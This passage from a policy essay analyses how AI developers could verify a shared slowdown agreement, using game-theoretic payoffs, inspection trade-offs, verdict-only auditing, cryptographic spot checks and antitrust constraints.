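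DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version, known as a folk theorem. Devices like these can sustain any outcome that the players could achieve together, provided that each type of player expects at least as much as it would get if the others tried to hold its payoff down. This includes every efficient outcome, so in principle no bargain has to fail because of private information. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges (2013) allowed conditional commitments but not conditional disclosure, and it also required terms that gave no player a reason to lie about its type. The terms for A and B would fail this requirement, because a weak B would claim to be strong.

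The theorem assumes that players can't falsify what they disclose, can read each other's devices, and can't depart from their own. It also assumes that they agree on the odds of each type before they start. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that computer programs that read each other's code could act as such devices, but they present this as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems can't do it. For developers, the most doubtful assumption is that A can bind itself not to use the training method. A's researchers can't forget what they have seen, and B would struggle to prove that they had used the method.

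Developers could still copy part of the idea by depositing their figures with an auditor who publishes all of them or none. No developer would then disclose its secrets and get nothing in return, as OpenAI did, and each would know that if it refused, it would learn nothing new about the others. But this arrangement makes only the disclosure conditional. To address the commitment problem as well, the developers would have to add the terms of a slowdown and a penalty that someone could enforce.

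### When an inspection reveals too much

The training method in that example illustrates a general problem. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that they endanger it. An inspector who can find a hidden weapon may also learn how to destroy the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the inspections of Iraq after the Gulf War, great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War.

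The earlier gunslinger example shows how an agreement can fail in this way. An even split was worth 0.5 to each developer, an open race 0.4, and successful cheating 0.55. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating developer with probability d before it gains anything, and both sides then race on equal terms. Cheating is now worth 0.4d + 0.55(1 − d), so it stops being attractive once d is at least one third. But inspections also expose secrets, which lowers a developer's payoff by k whether or not it cheats. A developer will accept inspections only if k is at most 0.1.

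| Type of inspection | d | k | Value of honesty | Value of cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Developers cheat |
| Thorough | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.325 | Developers prefer to race |
| Thorough, but inspectors report only a verdict | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.455 | The agreement holds |

In the first two cases, both developers would like a slowdown, but better inspections only replace one reason it fails with another. The slowdown works in the third case because inspectors see a lot but pass on very little of it.

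METR encountered this trade-off in its work at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster.

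Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. As quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a roadmap for others to go faster". His argument is self-serving but probably right. As with the submarine tracking described earlier, a research method loses its value once rivals know it, and here its spread would also speed up the race.

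### Reporting only a verdict

A trusted third party can reduce the trade-off by telling rivals only whether a developer has stayed within a limit. METR is a plausible candidate because it has already examined several companies' internal models. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it access and free use of their models.

A verdict is most useful when the limit is precise. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too. If an agreement forbade AI from doubling the speed of research, honest evaluators could disagree about whether a company had broken it. A limit on perplexity would be easier to judge. An evaluator could keep a test text that no developer had seen, run it on each company's newest model at that company's offices, and report only whether the score had crossed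 the limit. This would solve the problem of comparing different data and tokenisers, and rivals would not learn the score. The evaluator would still need a second test for improvements made after pretraining.

Companies may be willing to trust a nonprofit in Berkeley, but the American and Chinese governments probably would not both do so. Tim Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent approaches, including security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and programmes for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test most of the technology.

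Some proposals rely on spot checks. A developer records a cryptographic hash of each segment of its training, which commits it to a record of what it did without revealing that record. An inspector later picks a few segments at random and reruns them on a secure computer that reports only whether the results match. Suppose a developer has falsified 500 segments and the inspector reruns 1% of all segments, leaving the other 99% private. The chance of missing all 500 falsified segments is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

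Such checks can verify how much computing power a developer used and for what, but only on the chips they cover. A state could hide other chips, though it would have trouble hiding a very large data centre. Computing power is also a poor measure of capability, as the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5 showed. If AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to train, a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models every year, so negotiators would have to keep lowering it.

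### Competition law and close races

Companies that agree on limits may break the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could count as one. Safety may not be enough of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers' association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous.

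Exchanging information can also help competitors coordinate prices. American regulators' guidance for health care, which other industries also relied on, protected certain exchanges until the regulators withdrew it in 2023. A third party had to run the exchange, use data at least three months old, and combine figures from at least five firms. AI developers would have had trouble running a useful exchange under those conditions, because data that old may describe a previous generation of models and combined figures would hide which developer had crossed a limit.

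A company that publishes its own figures without consulting anyone, as OpenAI did, faces much less legal risk than companies that arrange a conditional exchange, which requires an agreement. Congress could remove the difficulty by imposing the limit itself or by exempting safety agreements. An exemption would need to be narrow, because companies could also use joint safety talks to keep prices high.

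Publishing every developer's score might also make the race more dangerous, because rivals that learn they are almost level have the strongest reason to cut safety. This is another argument for reporting only whether each developer is within the limit. Even then, a developer that stopped at the limit would reveal to its rivals that it had got there first.

A shared limit could produce a close race, since all the developers waiting at it would restart from the same point when it rises. Pachocki wants a series of such limits, so this could happen repeatedly. An auditor could reduce the problem by recording when each developer reached the limit and letting them resume in the same order, with the same gaps. If A arrived in March and B in May, and the monitoring milestone came in August, A would restart in August and B in October. A would keep its two-month lead and have less reason to refuse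 the limit. B might object that a pause was its best chance to catch up, and would accept the arrangement only if it expected to do worse by racing.
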